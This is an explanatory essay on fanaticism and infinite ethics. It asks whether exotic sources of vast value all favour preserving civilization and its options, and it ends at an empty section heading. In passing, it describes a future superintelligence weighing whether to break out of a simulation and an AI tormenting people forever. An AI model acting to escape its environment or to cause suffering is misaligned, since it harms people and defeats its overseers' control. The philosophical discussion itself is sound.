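# Do all exotic sources of vast value recommend the same thing now? Survival, open options and the hypotheses that disagree

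## What are the exotic sources of value, and why might they dominate a decision?

An exotic hypothesis is a speculative claim that, if true, means our choices could affect vastly more value than ordinary physics and ethics suggest, possibly an infinite amount. Examples include the claims that a far-future civilization could compute forever, that an intelligent species could create new universes, and that our world is a simulation inside a larger one. These ideas come from physics, religion and philosophy, and people who take one of them seriously often dismiss the others. They raise a common problem for ethics, because if one of them has even a small chance of being true, the value at stake may outweigh everything else a person could do with the same time or money.

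The hypotheses seem to call for very different projects. Someone who believes in endless computation might fund research into strange forms of matter, while someone who believes in heaven might fund missionaries. Yet several writers think the disagreement makes little difference today. In *On infinite ethics*, Carlsmith guesses that the best present response to the possibility of infinite value is to help humanity become wise and technologically mature, and to leave the question to that civilization. According to the convergence claim, which generalizes this idea, the best action now is to preserve civilization, its options and its capacity to grow wise, whichever exotic hypothesis is true. Judging that claim first requires understanding how a remote possibility could dominate a decision.

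### Expected value and Dyson's Wager

The expected value of an option is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose one option saves a single life for certain, so its expected value is 1 life. Another option has a one-in-a-million chance of saving ten million lives and otherwise saves nobody, so its expected value is 0.000001 × 10,000,000 = 10 lives. Expected value theory ranks options by this number alone, so it favors the second option, even though that option will almost certainly save nobody. The same holds at much lower probabilities if the number of lives that could be saved is large enough. A 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of saving 10¹⁰¹ lives also has an expected value of 10 lives.

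Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* applies this arithmetic to a choice between two charities. A donor has $2,000. One charity distributes bednets against malaria and will certainly prevent one death with this money. (The price is roughly realistic; Wilkinson cites a 2019 estimate of $3,710 per child's death prevented.) The other charity researches computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the very distant future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably does not, positronium computers might one day run infinitely many blissful lives, and this donation has a minute chance of helping to bring this about where it would otherwise not happen. Wilkinson calls the case Dyson's Wager, after the physicist Freeman Dyson, who first proposed computing with positronium. Giving to the research is an example of a direct bet, which means spending resources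 today to realize the value that would be possible if one exotic hypothesis were true.

Expected value theory favours the research even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, a number larger than the count of atoms in the observable universe, and even if the bednets would save a billion people instead of one. Most people find this conclusion intuitively wrong, and Wilkinson admits that he does too.

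The principle behind the verdict is fanaticism, the view that any certain good is worse than some tiny chance of a sufficiently greater good. More exactly, for any probability ε above zero and any finite value *v*, there is a finite value *V* so large that a chance ε of *V*, with nothing otherwise, is better than *v* for sure. Fanaticism therefore does not require infinite value, but it does require that value have no upper limit, as in totalism, the theory that the value of an outcome is the sum of the value in all the lives it contains. Wilkinson argues that most rival theories of value allow similar cases.

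Fanaticism is harder to reject than it sounds, because a chain of reasonable-looking trades leads to it. Compared with saving one life for certain, a 99.9999% chance of saving ten billion lives seems better. So does reducing the odds by the same proportion again for another enormous increase in the number of lives. After about 230 million such trades, the chance of saving anybody is below 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. If each option is better than the one before, and "better than" is transitive, the last option is better than the first. Wilkinson concedes that one can stop the chain by refusing a trade somewhere, and that this may seem a minor drawback. His stronger argument is that people who deny fanaticism must sometimes let the ranking of two present options depend on remote events that neither option affects, such as what happened in ancient Egypt. Tarsney (2024), in *Against anti‐fanaticism*, likewise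 argues that the intuitions against fanaticism, in full generality, conflict with three very plausible principles. One of them is acyclicity, which forbids rankings that run in a circle. The main alternatives, such as ignoring tiny probabilities or capping how much value can count, have problems of their own.

### What changes when the payoff is infinite

Someone who is fanatical only about finite payoffs still has to calculate expected values, and a long shot may no longer be the best choice if its odds turn out a thousand times worse than expected. With an infinite payoff, no finite correction to the odds matters, because infinity multiplied by 10⁻¹⁰⁰ is still infinity. Carlsmith's deliberately silly example is a single barely conscious, slightly happy lizard that floats in space forever. A utilitarian who puts infinite value first would give up any finite utopia for any chance of creating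 that lizard. This utilitarian can't dismiss such choices as unrealistic, because any non-zero credence in an infinite payoff is enough to create one, and a credence of exactly zero would rule out ever getting evidence for it.

Infinite payoffs also make it hard to tell good long shots from bad ones. In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord (2025) attributes this to the standard number system, which has only one positive infinity, so all infinitely valuable options come out equal. A half chance of an infinite prize then has the same expected value as the prize itself. Ord proposes using hyperreal numbers, an extension of the real numbers with many different infinite sizes. If an endless stream of benefits worth 1 a day has the infinite value ω, a stream worth 2 a day has the value 2ω, and a half chance of the first stream is worth ω/2. This restores the sensible preference for better odds. But even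 a one-in-a-million chance of the first stream still outweighs any finite good, because ω divided by a million exceeds every ordinary number.

An infinite universe causes a problem for ethics even for someone who never gambles. In *Infinite Ethics*, Bostrom (2011) thinks our world probably already contains infinitely many happy and unhappy people. We can add or remove only a finite amount of good, which in standard arithmetic leaves an infinite total unchanged. An ethics that ranks actions by the total would then be indifferent between causing a holocaust and preventing one. Bostrom calls this infinitarian paralysis and thinks we should reject any theory that cannot avoid it. Carlsmith is less worried about this problem because we can count the value an action adds instead of the total. He thinks it is harder to compare two infinite outcomes.

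### The hypotheses

Our actions might influence infinite value in two ways. Causal influence runs through a chain of causes and effects from the action to the outcome. In acausal influence, one's choice bears on the choices of distant agents who reason similarly, even though it doesn't cause them. A rough analogy is a pair of identical calculators on opposite sides of the world. Neither affects the other, but anyone who types a sum into one learns what the other would display for the same sum. As Carlsmith explains, the speed of light and the growth of entropy seem to keep our causal reach finite, so the causal route to infinite value probably requires new science. The acausal route is compatible with fairly mainstream science but requires a less orthodox decision theory.

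| Hypothesis | What it claims | How we would affect the value | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite computation | A civilization could run infinitely many computations, and with them infinitely much conscious life | Causally, by building and running the computers | New physics |
| Baby universes | An intelligent species could create new universes, perhaps infinite ones | Causally, by making them | New physics |
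| Simulation | Our world runs on a computer in a larger world that permits far more value | Causally, by escaping or by earning a reward from the simulators | New physics, in the form of the larger world's laws |
| Branching quantum worlds | Quantum events split the world, and each branch adds its full value | Causally, by producing more branches or moving benefits to later times | Neither, but a disputed reading of existing physics and a disputed way of counting value |
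| Afterlife | People survive death into an endless good or bad state | Causally, by changing who comes to exist or where they end up | Neither, but a religious or metaphysical claim |
| Acausal influence | An infinite universe contains infinitely many agents whose choices match ours | Acausally, by choosing as we would want all of them to choose | New decision theory |

Infinite computation has the most detailed physics behind it, but that physics is discouraging. Dyson's condition, as stated in *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe*, is that life performs infinitely many computations using a finite total amount of energy. He proposed that life could do this by hibernating, thinking in short bursts and radiating away its waste heat during long sleeps. This fails if a cosmological constant, a fixed energy of empty space, dominates the universe. According to *Life, The Universe,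 and Nothing*, such a universe contains background radiation at a constant temperature, and life cannot function at anything colder. Hibernation would also require an alarm clock that never breaks. Krauss and Starkman add in *Universal Limits on Computation* that in an accelerating universe like the one we observe, a civilization can reach only a finite volume even in infinite time. Endless computation therefore requires current cosmology to be wrong or incomplete.

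Proposals for making a universe in a laboratory date from the late 1980s. *How to create a universe* describes their starting point, a bubble of "false vacuum", a region of space in a raised energy state surrounded by ordinary vacuum. Above a critical size, the bubble inflates. *From Black Holes to Baby Universes* (2018) explains that, in the version relevant here, the bubble tunnels into its own spacetime and the passage back to the parent universe then closes. The makers would have no causal contact with the new universe. They could influence the value inside it only at the moment of creation, so they would have little chance to learn by trial and error.

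The branching hypothesis starts from the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs, each in its own world. Schwitzgebel (2018), in *How to Create Immensely Valuable New Worlds by Donning Your Sunglasses*, observes that a photon meeting a polarized lens is such an event. A person wearing sunglasses on a beach might split the world about 10¹⁸ times a second, and so create 2 to the power of 10¹⁸ worlds. If each is worth as much as the original, a day at the beach is better than any donation to charity, even for someone with only a 0.001% credence in splitting. This is fanaticism even though the number of worlds is finite. *Ethics in Many Worlds* draws a different practical lesson from branching. If every world became ten worlds each day, a two-hour treat ten days from now would reach ten billion copies of its recipient and so be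 better than a five-hour treat today.

Both arguments depend on counting branches equally. Physicists who accept many worlds normally weight each branch by the Born rule, the formula that yields the probabilities seen in experiments. Paul Christiano objected in a comment on Schwitzgebel's post that the weights of two new worlds add up to the weight of the old one, so splitting need not create any value. Schwitzgebel answered that the rule guides decisions about what will happen but does not settle how much a world matters once it exists. The objection still looks strong, because counting every branch equally lacks the observational support that the Born rule has.

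Simulation and afterlife hypotheses have less to do with known physics. Escaping a simulation would bring infinite value only if such value were possible in the world outside, and we have no evidence about that world's laws. The afterlife hypothesis is familiar from Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that even a small chance of eternal happiness justifies any earthly sacrifice. Bostrom notes that an individual can avoid Pascal's conclusion by not wanting heaven infinitely much. People who judge outcomes by adding up value across lives can't avoid it this way, because they are already committed to calling some worlds infinitely good.

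The key premise for acausal influence is cosmological. Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin write in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology* that recent cosmology indicates that every history with a non-zero probability occurs in infinitely many regions of spacetime, so there are infinitely many civilizations exactly like ours. Carlsmith asks what this means for a person choosing between a $5,000 donation that saves a life and a family vacation. Evidential decision theory favours the act that would be the best evidence of a good outcome. On this theory, the donation counts as saving infinitely many lives and giving up infinitely many vacations, because it is strong evidence that all the person's counterparts donate too. On causal decision theory, which considers only what an act brings about, the donation counts as saving one life.

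Carlsmith considers this the most plausible route to infinite value, leaving aside any that simulations might allow. As he understands it, an infinite universe is somewhere between plausible and probable, and his best guess is that some acausal decision theory is correct. He says only that baby universes and unlimited computers are hard to rule out, and he is even more sceptical about religions. He says his confidence in the cosmology is second-hand, and he quotes the physicist Sean Carroll, who regards the size of the universe as an open question.

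Each hypothesis also has a negative version. Endless computers could produce endless misery, and a new universe could contain more suffering than joy. More branches would be bad if life in them were bad. Simulators might switch us off, and *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* reports that Bostrom once ranked this third among the probable causes of human extinction. The negative version of the afterlife is hell, and *Effective Altruism, Disaster Prevention, and the Possibility of Hell* argues that even a gentler doctrine, on which the damned cease to exist, involves an infinite or indefinitely large loss per person. Acausal influence would multiply the harm we do as well as the good. An option with some chance of infinite good and some chance of infinite harm has no defined expected value in the standard number system, so the possible good is not enough to settle whether to take it.

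### Option value, existential catastrophe and lock-in

Someone unsure which hypothesis is true, or whether acting on it would do good or harm, has a reason to wait. Option value is the extra value of keeping a choice open because one may learn something before making it. Suppose one of two projects is worth 100, the other is worth nothing, and they currently look equally promising. Choosing today has an expected value of 50, but choosing after reliable evidence shows which project is valuable raises that to 100. The option to wait is therefore worth 50, minus any value lost through the delay.

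An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as a collapse from which civilization never recovers. It destroys option value because nobody is left to use what later inquiry might reveal.

Lock-in occurs when values or institutions become so stable that correcting them later is practically impossible. One example would be an unshakeable world government that forbade all inquiry into these questions. Its subjects might live long, comfortable lives, and their descendants might fill the galaxy, without ever being able to act on whichever hypothesis was true.

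## What is the argument that they all recommend the same thing?

In *Infinite Ethics*, Bostrom makes an early form of the convergence claim while trying to solve infinitarian paralysis, the result that no finite act can change the total value of a world that already contains infinite good and infinite bad. He tries several changes to theories that add up value. One of them makes our acts matter again but makes its followers fanatical about infinite value. Bostrom then asks how strangely these fanatics would behave, and his answer contains many of the ideas that later writers develop.

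### The extended decision rule

The repair starts from the possibility that the world might be finite. Suppose someone can either feed the starving or commit genocide. In an infinite world neither act changes the total value, but in a finite one feeding the starving is far better. Feeding the starving is therefore never worse and may be better, which seems reason enough to choose it, even for someone who thinks a finite world is unlikely.

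Bostrom generalizes this reasoning into what he calls the extended decision rule, which has two steps:

1. For each available act, take the probability that the world contains infinite good and at most finite bad, given that one performs the act. Subtract the probability that it contains infinite bad and at most finite good. Keep only the acts for which this difference is largest.
2. If several acts remain, choose the one with the highest expected value on the supposition that the world is finite.

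Some invented numbers show how the steps work together.

| Act | Chance of infinite good | Chance of infinite bad | Difference | Lives saved if the world is finite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 1% | 2% | 100 |
| B | 2.5% | 0.5% | 2% | 1,000 |
| C | 4% | 3% | 1% | 1,000,000 |

The first step eliminates C, even though C offers the best chance of infinite good and would save the most lives in a finite world. A and B tie at 2%, and B wins in the second step because it saves more lives. For Pascal's wager, the philosopher George Schlesinger had proposed a simpler principle, which is to choose the option most likely to secure the reward when every option has infinite expected value. That principle would favor C because it ignores the chance of an infinite penalty. Bostrom corrects this by subtracting that chance from the chance of infinite good.

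Worlds with infinite amounts of both good and bad count toward neither probability. Bostrom thinks we probably live in such a world, so anyone who follows the rule has to base every decision on possibilities they consider unlikely.

### Why the exotic possibilities do not cancel out

The first step has absolute priority over the second, so one should give up any amount of finite value to increase the difference between the probability of infinite good and that of infinite bad. If an act would raise the probability of infinite good by a hundred-trillionth of a percentage point without making infinite bad any likelier, the rule requires it even if it would certainly destroy a million human species.

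This verdict might be tolerable if such choices never arose, but any non-zero probability of an infinite payoff creates one, as with Carlsmith's lizard. People who adopted the rule might therefore become obsessed in ordinary life with far-fetched stories, such as one about a god who rewards some odd behavior with infinite good.

A defender of the rule can answer that for every god who would reward an atrocity with infinite good, we can imagine an equally probable god who would respond with infinite bad. Since we have no information that favors one over the other, the two cancel out, and we can decide on ordinary finite considerations.

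Bostrom rejects this answer because the cancellation would have to be exact, "down to the nineteenth decimal place and beyond". The second step applies only to acts that tie in the first, so if any difference remains, finite value plays no part in the decision. A person's probabilities for strange scenarios depend on how simple the scenarios seem, on loose analogies, on what various authorities have said and on hunches. Bostrom thinks it would be almost miraculous if these influences always balanced perfectly. The answer may even make things worse, because the rule requires an enormous sacrifice even if only a hunch breaks the tie.

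The same objection applies to anyone who defends ordinary priorities by saying that we know nothing about the exotic hypotheses. That defense fails if we know even a little, and we do. It would be better to argue that the little we know favors ordinary priorities.

### Stabilizing assumptions

Bostrom calls the premise of this better defence an empirical stabilizing assumption. The assumption is that some infinite scenarios are more likely than others, and that the acts that do best in the most likely ones are roughly those that common morality already recommends. It is "stabilizing" because it keeps a fanatic's deliberations close to common sense, and "empirical" because it is false in some possible worlds, so we would need evidence to believe it of ours.

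In the theological version, by far the most likely infinite scenario is one in which humans are the only intelligent species in a finite universe and a god holds them collectively responsible. If humanity as a whole exceeds some threshold of moral merit, as traditionally understood, God gives everyone an infinitely long life in heaven; otherwise, God soon ends the world. A fanatic who believed this would behave morally and encourage others to do the same.

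In the naturalistic version, our descendants discover new physics that lets them create infinitely many people in a cosmos that would otherwise have been finite. Our actions now have some effect, however small, on whether they get that far and whether they use the power well. Bostrom thinks that ending world hunger would more likely raise than lower the chance of a good result, and that gratuitous genocide would more likely lower it. Working toward a decent society therefore looks like a good way to promote the infinitely valuable outcome. The argument doesn't require the scenario to be probable, because a fanatic only has to compare the chances of success under different courses of action.

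The two versions agree on a great deal, which anticipates the convergence claim, but they can recommend different actions. A government that secured humanity's survival by deceiving its citizens might improve the odds in the naturalistic scenario but lower humanity's moral merit in the theological one. Bostrom doesn't need the two versions to agree, because he supposes in each case that one scenario is far likelier than the rest. The convergence claim is stronger because it has to hold whichever hypothesis is true.

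The naturalistic version also depends on the cosmos being finite. If the cosmos already contained infinite bad, adding infinitely many happy people would not produce a world with infinite good and only finite bad, so the extended decision rule would assign no value to adding them. This is awkward for Bostrom's version, given his view of cosmology. It is less of a problem for someone who, like Carlsmith, counts the value an action adds instead of the total.

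Bostrom also considers that a fanatic might try to find out more. If we know so little about infinite scenarios, even a slight improvement in our understanding would have enormous value under the rule. That seems to call for spending heavily on cosmology, theology and philosophy. But he adds that indirect contributions count too, and that building a fairer, richer and more educated society may be an efficient way to ensure that an understanding of these questions eventually guides public policy. This is already close to the advice to survive and grow wiser.

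Bostrom does not endorse any of this as a solution. Both examples suppose that we are convinced of the scenario, and he warns that anyone unwilling to commit to some such assumption still faces the threat of fanaticism. By the end of the paper he says it is not entirely clear that the assumption the rule needs is true. He also worries that the justification is too "brittle" to be the real reason genocide is wrong. If the evidence for an infinite world grew stronger and the link between our acts and the world's total value grew weaker, the wrongness of genocide would depend on an ever slimmer possibility. A defender can say that only the ultimate reason is so strange, and that the immediate reasons, such as the harm to the victims and the wars that follow, are still the familiar ones. Bostrom gives this reply some weight but still counts the theory's dependence on far-fetched speculation against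 it.

### Uncertainty about what is valuable

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) gives similar advice without relying on a claim about which infinite scenario is most likely. His main argument is that, on many theories of value, even a small reduction in the risk of existential catastrophe has enormous expected value. He also argues that people who are "profoundly uncertain about our ultimate aims" should see great option value in preserving, and ideally improving, humanity's ability to recognize value and to steer the future accordingly. In his view, the best way to make a valuable future likely is to ensure that there will be a later humanity that has great powers and is inclined to use them wisely.

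This extends the argument to a different kind of ignorance. A person might know all of physics and still not know whether a billion identical copies of a happy life are worth more than one. Better observations won't settle that, but a civilization that survives will have more time to think about it. The passage also doesn't mention infinity, so people who reject fanaticism can accept it too.

The argument depends heavily on the condition about wisdom. In this passage, Bostrom makes a wise humanity the goal, which is more demanding than survival, but he does not argue that whoever survives will use their power wisely. His practical rule in the same paper, maxipok, is simpler. It says that altruists should maximize the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) criticizes this rule on the grounds that many interventions can substantially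 influence the long-term future in other ways. An exclusive focus on existential risk would make sense if the likely futures divided sharply into two levels of value. If there are many levels, a policy that makes a good future somewhat better can compete with one that prevents a disaster. This criticism applies only partly to the convergence claim, because growing wiser is also a way to improve a future that contains no catastrophe.

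Wei Dai's 2018 post *Beyond Astronomical Waste* makes wisdom the center of the argument. It starts from the disappointing thought that our universe may be too small. A total utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible, should therefore look for ways to affect universes with far more computing power than ours. Such a universe may be running ours as a simulation. Dai takes this possibility seriously because of a hypothesis associated with the physicist Max Tegmark. It holds that every mathematical structure exists, which would seem to imply that many richer universes contain simulations of ours.

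Dai would leave it to a superintelligence descended from us to work out whether trying to break out is advisable. The superintelligence would then use some of this universe's resources to search for richer universes that simulate us or that our decisions could otherwise affect, and to calculate how we should influence them for the better.

Almost every step of that plan could fail unnoticed. Our descendants might overlook the possibility or miscalculate its expected value. They might meet processes or beings so unfamiliar that they could not tell whether these had value. An engineer whose bridge collapses learns that the design was bad, but Dai sees no comparable feedback for these mainly philosophical questions. A civilization could therefore survive, fill its galaxy and still waste nearly everything it might have achieved. Dai concludes that we should preserve and improve our collective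 philosophical competence, and sees advanced AI as the best foreseeable opportunity to do so.

Dai also considers whether the plan is a case of Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises an astronomical reward in exchange for your wallet and a naive expected value calculation favors handing it over. Dai isn't sure, and says we might turn out to have the same reason to stay in our simulation as to refuse the stranger. But Dai proposes only that we get into a position where we can work out whether to pursue such a payoff. Even someone who suspects that all reasoning about vast payoffs is confused can accept that, since a wiser civilization would be better placed to expose the confusion.

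In *On infinite ethics*, Carlsmith gives the most explicit case for leaving the matter to our successors. A civilization that lasted long enough would understand the ethics of infinity much better than we do, know which infinite things it could do, and be far better at carrying out the projects it judged worthwhile. If it turned out that we had been having infinite effects all along through acausal influence, our successors would also be wiser and more skillful about that.

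Carlsmith expects the gap in understanding to be very large. Successors would need all the mathematics relevant to infinity, including infinities far bigger than the ones philosophers usually discuss, along with solutions to the main problems of cosmology, physics, metaphysics and epistemology. They would probably have to recast everything in concepts that we cannot grasp. They could build an ethics and a decision theory only after doing all this. He thinks this would take more than a few papers, and he leaves open whether it makes sense to start now.

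He also doubts that wiser people will decide to ignore infinity. He can easily imagine them being horrified by how casually we treat the possibility of infinite benefits and harms. So he recommends deferring to our successors, even though he expects their priorities to look strange to us.

One of his reasons is that he distrusts present-day judgement, including his own. He says he would feel nervous about someone who left a job preventing biological catastrophes to help humanity break out of a simulation, or who converted to Catholicism because it seemed slightly more likely than the other religions. He thinks it is fine to let such ideas inform one's picture of the world, with humility, but bad to do "brittle and stupid stuff" because of them. He would trust a wise and empowered humanity with these ideas much more than he would trust people who have thought about them for a few hours, weeks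 or years.

Carlsmith's advice is close to what longtermists already give. Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority, and the usual argument for it relies on the very large but finite number of people who may live later. *A Stranger Priority?*, Carlsmith's (2022) doctoral thesis, examines how exotic ideas disrupt that argument. He borrows Ajeya Cotra's comparison of following philosophical arguments to riding a "train to crazy town". Carlsmith suggests that the train may not stop at longtermism, because the same habits of reasoning also lead to infinite impacts and simulations. Many critics, by contrast, think longtermists have already stayed on the train too long.

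If the convergence claim is correct, people who follow the arguments beyond longtermism will find new reasons for what longtermists were already doing. Carlsmith is more guarded in the thesis. He writes that following the arguments further may change our view of where they lead in ways that matter in practice, and that how to act in the meantime deserves philosophical analysis in itself.

### Foolish plans and less foolish ones

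The writers discussed so far are wary of direct bets, but a determined fanatic might call them timid. Shiller (2022), in *Fanatical EAs should support very weird projects*, argues that effective altruists (EAs, people who try to work out how to do the most good with their resources) who accept fanaticism should be creating quantum branches, converting people to a religion or researching even stranger possibilities. Shiller thinks this counts against fanaticism. If the argument is right, it also refutes the convergence claim for fanatics, since all three projects are direct bets.

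A commenter on the post replied that the conclusion doesn't follow, even for someone who places no upper limit on value. In the commenter's view, the mistake is to count the vast consequences of the strange project but not those of the sensible one. If baby universes or unlimited computers are possible, a much more advanced and stable civilization is a more promising way to obtain them than anything we could try today. Any plan for cosmic impact that includes an extremely foolish step is worse than a less foolish plan with the same aim. The commenter compared Shiller's fanatics to a caricature of people who care about global poverty, in which they mail all their food to famine regions until they starve, and so fail by their own standard.

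An example with invented numbers shows why the amount of value at stake doesn't affect the choice. Suppose a grant to a physics laboratory today would raise the chance that somebody creates a vast new universe by 1 in 10²⁰. The same money spent on preventing nuclear war might raise civilization's chance of survival by 1 in 10⁹, and a surviving civilization might have a 1 in 10⁶ chance of creating the same universe. Preventing war would then raise the chance of a new universe by 1 in 10¹⁵, which is a hundred thousand times more than the grant would. Both options are multiplied by the value of the same universe, so the ratio stays the same whether that value is a trillion lives or 10¹⁰⁰. The choice therefore depends only on the probabilities, and sensible plans often do well when compared that way.

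The commenter's reply improves on the claim that exotic possibilities cancel out. It assumes only that we know enough to say which of two plans is more likely to reach a given source of vast value, rather than that we know nothing. We can often say that without knowing how anyone would reach it, because an extinct civilization, for example, can't create universes by any method.

But the reply works only if preserving civilization leads to the same prize as the direct bet. If a prize is available only now, a surviving civilization can't win it later, and even a foolish attempt may be the best option. Shiller hinted at this when answering the comment, saying that we might be much more powerful now than later. Shiller also allowed that a fanatic should perhaps want to save humanity so that it can chase long shots later, though this seemed an odd motivation. The commenter had conceded that a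 theory with no upper limit on value will still have implications that look weird and terrible by the standards of other values. But those implications will have to come from the most sophisticated analysis available, which is a reason to expect them later.

One defender of fanaticism has applied similar reasoning to charitable giving, comparing four kinds of charity for a donor who cares only about infinite value. The first is global health. Like any ordinary good deed, a donation to global health might turn out to be infinitely good if, for instance, history repeats forever or infinitely many duplicates of the donor make the same donation. But these possibilities multiply the value of every charity equally, so they give global health no advantage over the others.

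Evangelism probably does better, but even if the religion is certainly true, a dollar spent on it adds far less than one person to heaven in expectation. Next comes research into preventing astronomical amounts of suffering, such as an AI tormenting people forever. This research could affect infinitely many people, though nobody knows how effective it is.

On this argument, protecting and improving the long-term future ranks highest. There is some chance, however low, that our descendants could bring infinitely many people into existence. If there is also an afterlife, each of those people might enjoy it forever, so protecting the future could add infinitely many people to heaven, whereas evangelism adds a fraction of one person. Our descendants will also know more than we do about what matters most. On this ranking, the best causes are therefore reducing existential risk and making it more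 likely that the future contains wise, cooperative and morally reflective people.

This adds a direct comparison with a rival bet, using assumptions that favour that bet. Even someone who cares only about filling heaven has a reason to prevent human extinction. However, the ranking is a series of rough judgements, and the comparison with evangelism assumes that the additional people would go to heaven. A believer who thinks that most people are damned would draw a very different conclusion from the same arithmetic.

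### The argument in five premises

Put together, these writers suggest the following argument.

1. We do not know which exotic hypothesis is true, or how to value what it promises.
2. A mature civilization, with far better knowledge, technology and judgement than ours, would know better and could do more.
3. Little is lost by waiting for it.
4. It would act well on what it knew.
5. Our present efforts can change whether it arises.

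The conclusion is the convergence claim, which is meant to hold whichever hypothesis is true, so premises 2 to 5 must hold for each hypothesis separately. If waiting loses little on five hypotheses but is ruinous on a sixth, the sixth recommends something else.

All of these writers accept the first premise, for different reasons. Carlsmith shows how the available theories for comparing infinite outcomes break down, Bostrom, in the 2013 passage, cites our uncertainty about our ultimate aims, and Dai points to the lack of feedback on philosophical questions. But ignorance alone doesn't favor preserving options. A gambler who knows nothing about the horses gains by waiting only if better information will arrive before the race.

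The second premise therefore matters, and Carlsmith does the most to defend it. The half about physics is more secure. Knowledge of physics will very probably improve if civilization lasts, though we may learn that less is possible than we hoped. A critic who replied to *On infinite ethics* pointed out that most past changes to physics have tightened the limits on what is possible. Bostrom's point about relative probabilities weakens this objection, since a civilization with very poor prospects of infinite value may still have better ones than we do. It is harder to say how much a mature civilization would learn about questions that no observation can settle, and Dai worries that it might get them wrong.

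None of these writers argues at any length that we lose little by waiting. Bostrom assumes it in his naturalistic scenario, where our descendants are the ones with the technology to create infinitely many people, so we miss nothing in the meantime. Dai likewise leaves the important decisions to a future superintelligence. Carlsmith offers some indirect support. For a total utilitarian who wants to fill the universe with happy lives, a one-in-a-billion chance of controlling a billion galaxies is worth as much as one galaxy for sure. Carlsmith, crediting Nick Beckstead, doubts that the success of infinity-focused projects depends on resources in this proportional way. If one galaxy is enough to build whatever produces infinite value, then a delay that puts other galaxies out of reach matters less than it would to the utilitarian. But this only helps with hypotheses on which resources are what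 we lose by waiting.

These writers build the fourth premise into their description of the goal more often than any other. Bostrom writes in 2011 of descendants who use infinite powers for good ends, and in 2013 of a propensity to use great powers wisely. Carlsmith says that he trusts a *wise* and empowered humanity. A civilization that fits these descriptions will act well by definition, but this makes the fifth premise harder to satisfy, because we then have to influence whether a wise civilization arises, not just whether anyone survives. Dai addresses this most directly, treating competence as something we could fail to achieve and must work for now. The ranking of charities also counts wisdom and cooperation as separate aims. The commenter on Shiller's post specifies an advanced and stable civilization, which can still have terrible values.

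For someone who puts infinite value first, the fifth premise can be very weak. Bostrom asks only for "some probabilistic effect, however slim" on what our descendants do, and it is hard to deny that preventing a nuclear war would have at least that. People who reject fanaticism need a larger effect, and they can look for it in Bostrom's 2013 case for reducing existential risk. But the simulation hypothesis, itself one of the exotic hypotheses, threatens even the weak version of the premise. Carlsmith observes in the thesis that simulation arguments cast doubt on the belief that we live very early in the history of a civilization that will one day spread through the accessible universe. If our world is a simulation that its makers will switch off next century, nothing we do will produce a mature civilization inside it unless we can influence the makers.

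## Under what conditions does preserving options beat betting now?

For the convergence claim to be true, a civilization must gain enough from waiting, but none of these writers works out how much. Economists have studied a smaller version of the problem, the question of whether to develop wild land that nobody could later restore. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and a paper by Claude Henry from the same year showed that a planner who expects to learn more has an extra reason to leave the land alone for now.

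### The value of waiting to learn

The simplest case has two periods. A planner can convert a forest to farmland now, which is permanent, or preserve it and choose again later. The OECD's *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment* explains the idea with such a forest, though the numbers here are invented. Farming would earn 40 now and 100 later. The forest is worth 20 now. Later it will be worth either 200, if its species turn out to hold valuable genetic information, or 20, if they do not, with equal probability.

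| Policy | Now | Later, if the forest proves valuable | Later, if it does not | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convert now | 40 | 100 | 100 | 140 |
| Preserve permanently | 20 | 200 | 20 | 130 |
| Wait, then choose | 20 | 200 | 100 | 170 |

A planner who compares only the first two rows will convert the forest. Waiting is better than either, because the planner can then keep the forest if it turns out to be valuable and farm it if it turns out to be worthless. The 40 by which waiting beats permanent preservation is the forest's quasi-option value. Fisher (1997), in *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, describes this as the value of information about the future, conditional on not having developed the land yet. The "quasi" distinguishes it from an older notion of option value, which depends on risk aversion and can be negative. Quasi-option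 value is never negative, even for a planner who doesn't mind risk, because a planner who learns more can still do what they would have done without the information.

A positive quasi-option value does not guarantee that waiting is best. If farming earned 80 now instead of 40, converting would be worth 180 and would beat waiting. Attanasi and Montesano (2010) explain in *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty* that the prospect of information strengthens the case for preservation but is not always enough to justify it. The OECD chapter points out that waiting can also do damage. Spending on limiting global warming is irreversible, and so is the climate change that happens while people wait for better science.

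Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives as time passes, but sometimes it comes only from acting. A country has to drill to find out whether it has oil, and the deeper it drills, the more it learns. Attanasi and Montesano report earlier results showing that if only development produces information, the best policy is to develop at least a small part of the land. The same could be true of exotic hypotheses. If physicists can learn whether new universes are possible only by running early experiments, a patient civilization should fund a few of those experiments.

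The prospect of learning does not always favor the more cautious choice. According to Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Option Value and Flexibility*, the classical result relies on two features of the forest case: the benefits of each period add up, and the decision cannot be reversed. If it can be reversed at a cost that rises smoothly, better information can push today's decision in either direction. In the forest case, allowing reversal can change which choice is better. Suppose the planner could restore converted land for 30. Converting now, and restoring the forest only if it proved valuable, would be worth 40 + ½ × (200 − 30) + ½ × 100 = 175, which is more than the 170 from waiting.

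Attitudes to risk matter too. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, consider a good whose consumption may cause damage in the future. They find that the prospect of scientific progress justifies earlier prevention only if consumers' "prudence", roughly the strength of their motive to save against uncertainty, is more than twice their aversion to risk. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the classical result holds more widely than economists generally recognize, but that it fails when people are very reluctant to move consumption from one period to another.

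Extinction is the closest counterpart to cutting down the forest, since nobody can reverse it. Most direct bets leave later choices open. For example, a donor who pays for positronium research this year leaves later generations free to fund it again or drop it. The objection to such a bet is that the same money could have made extinction less likely, so the comparison depends on how much each use would achieve.

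### Good's theorem

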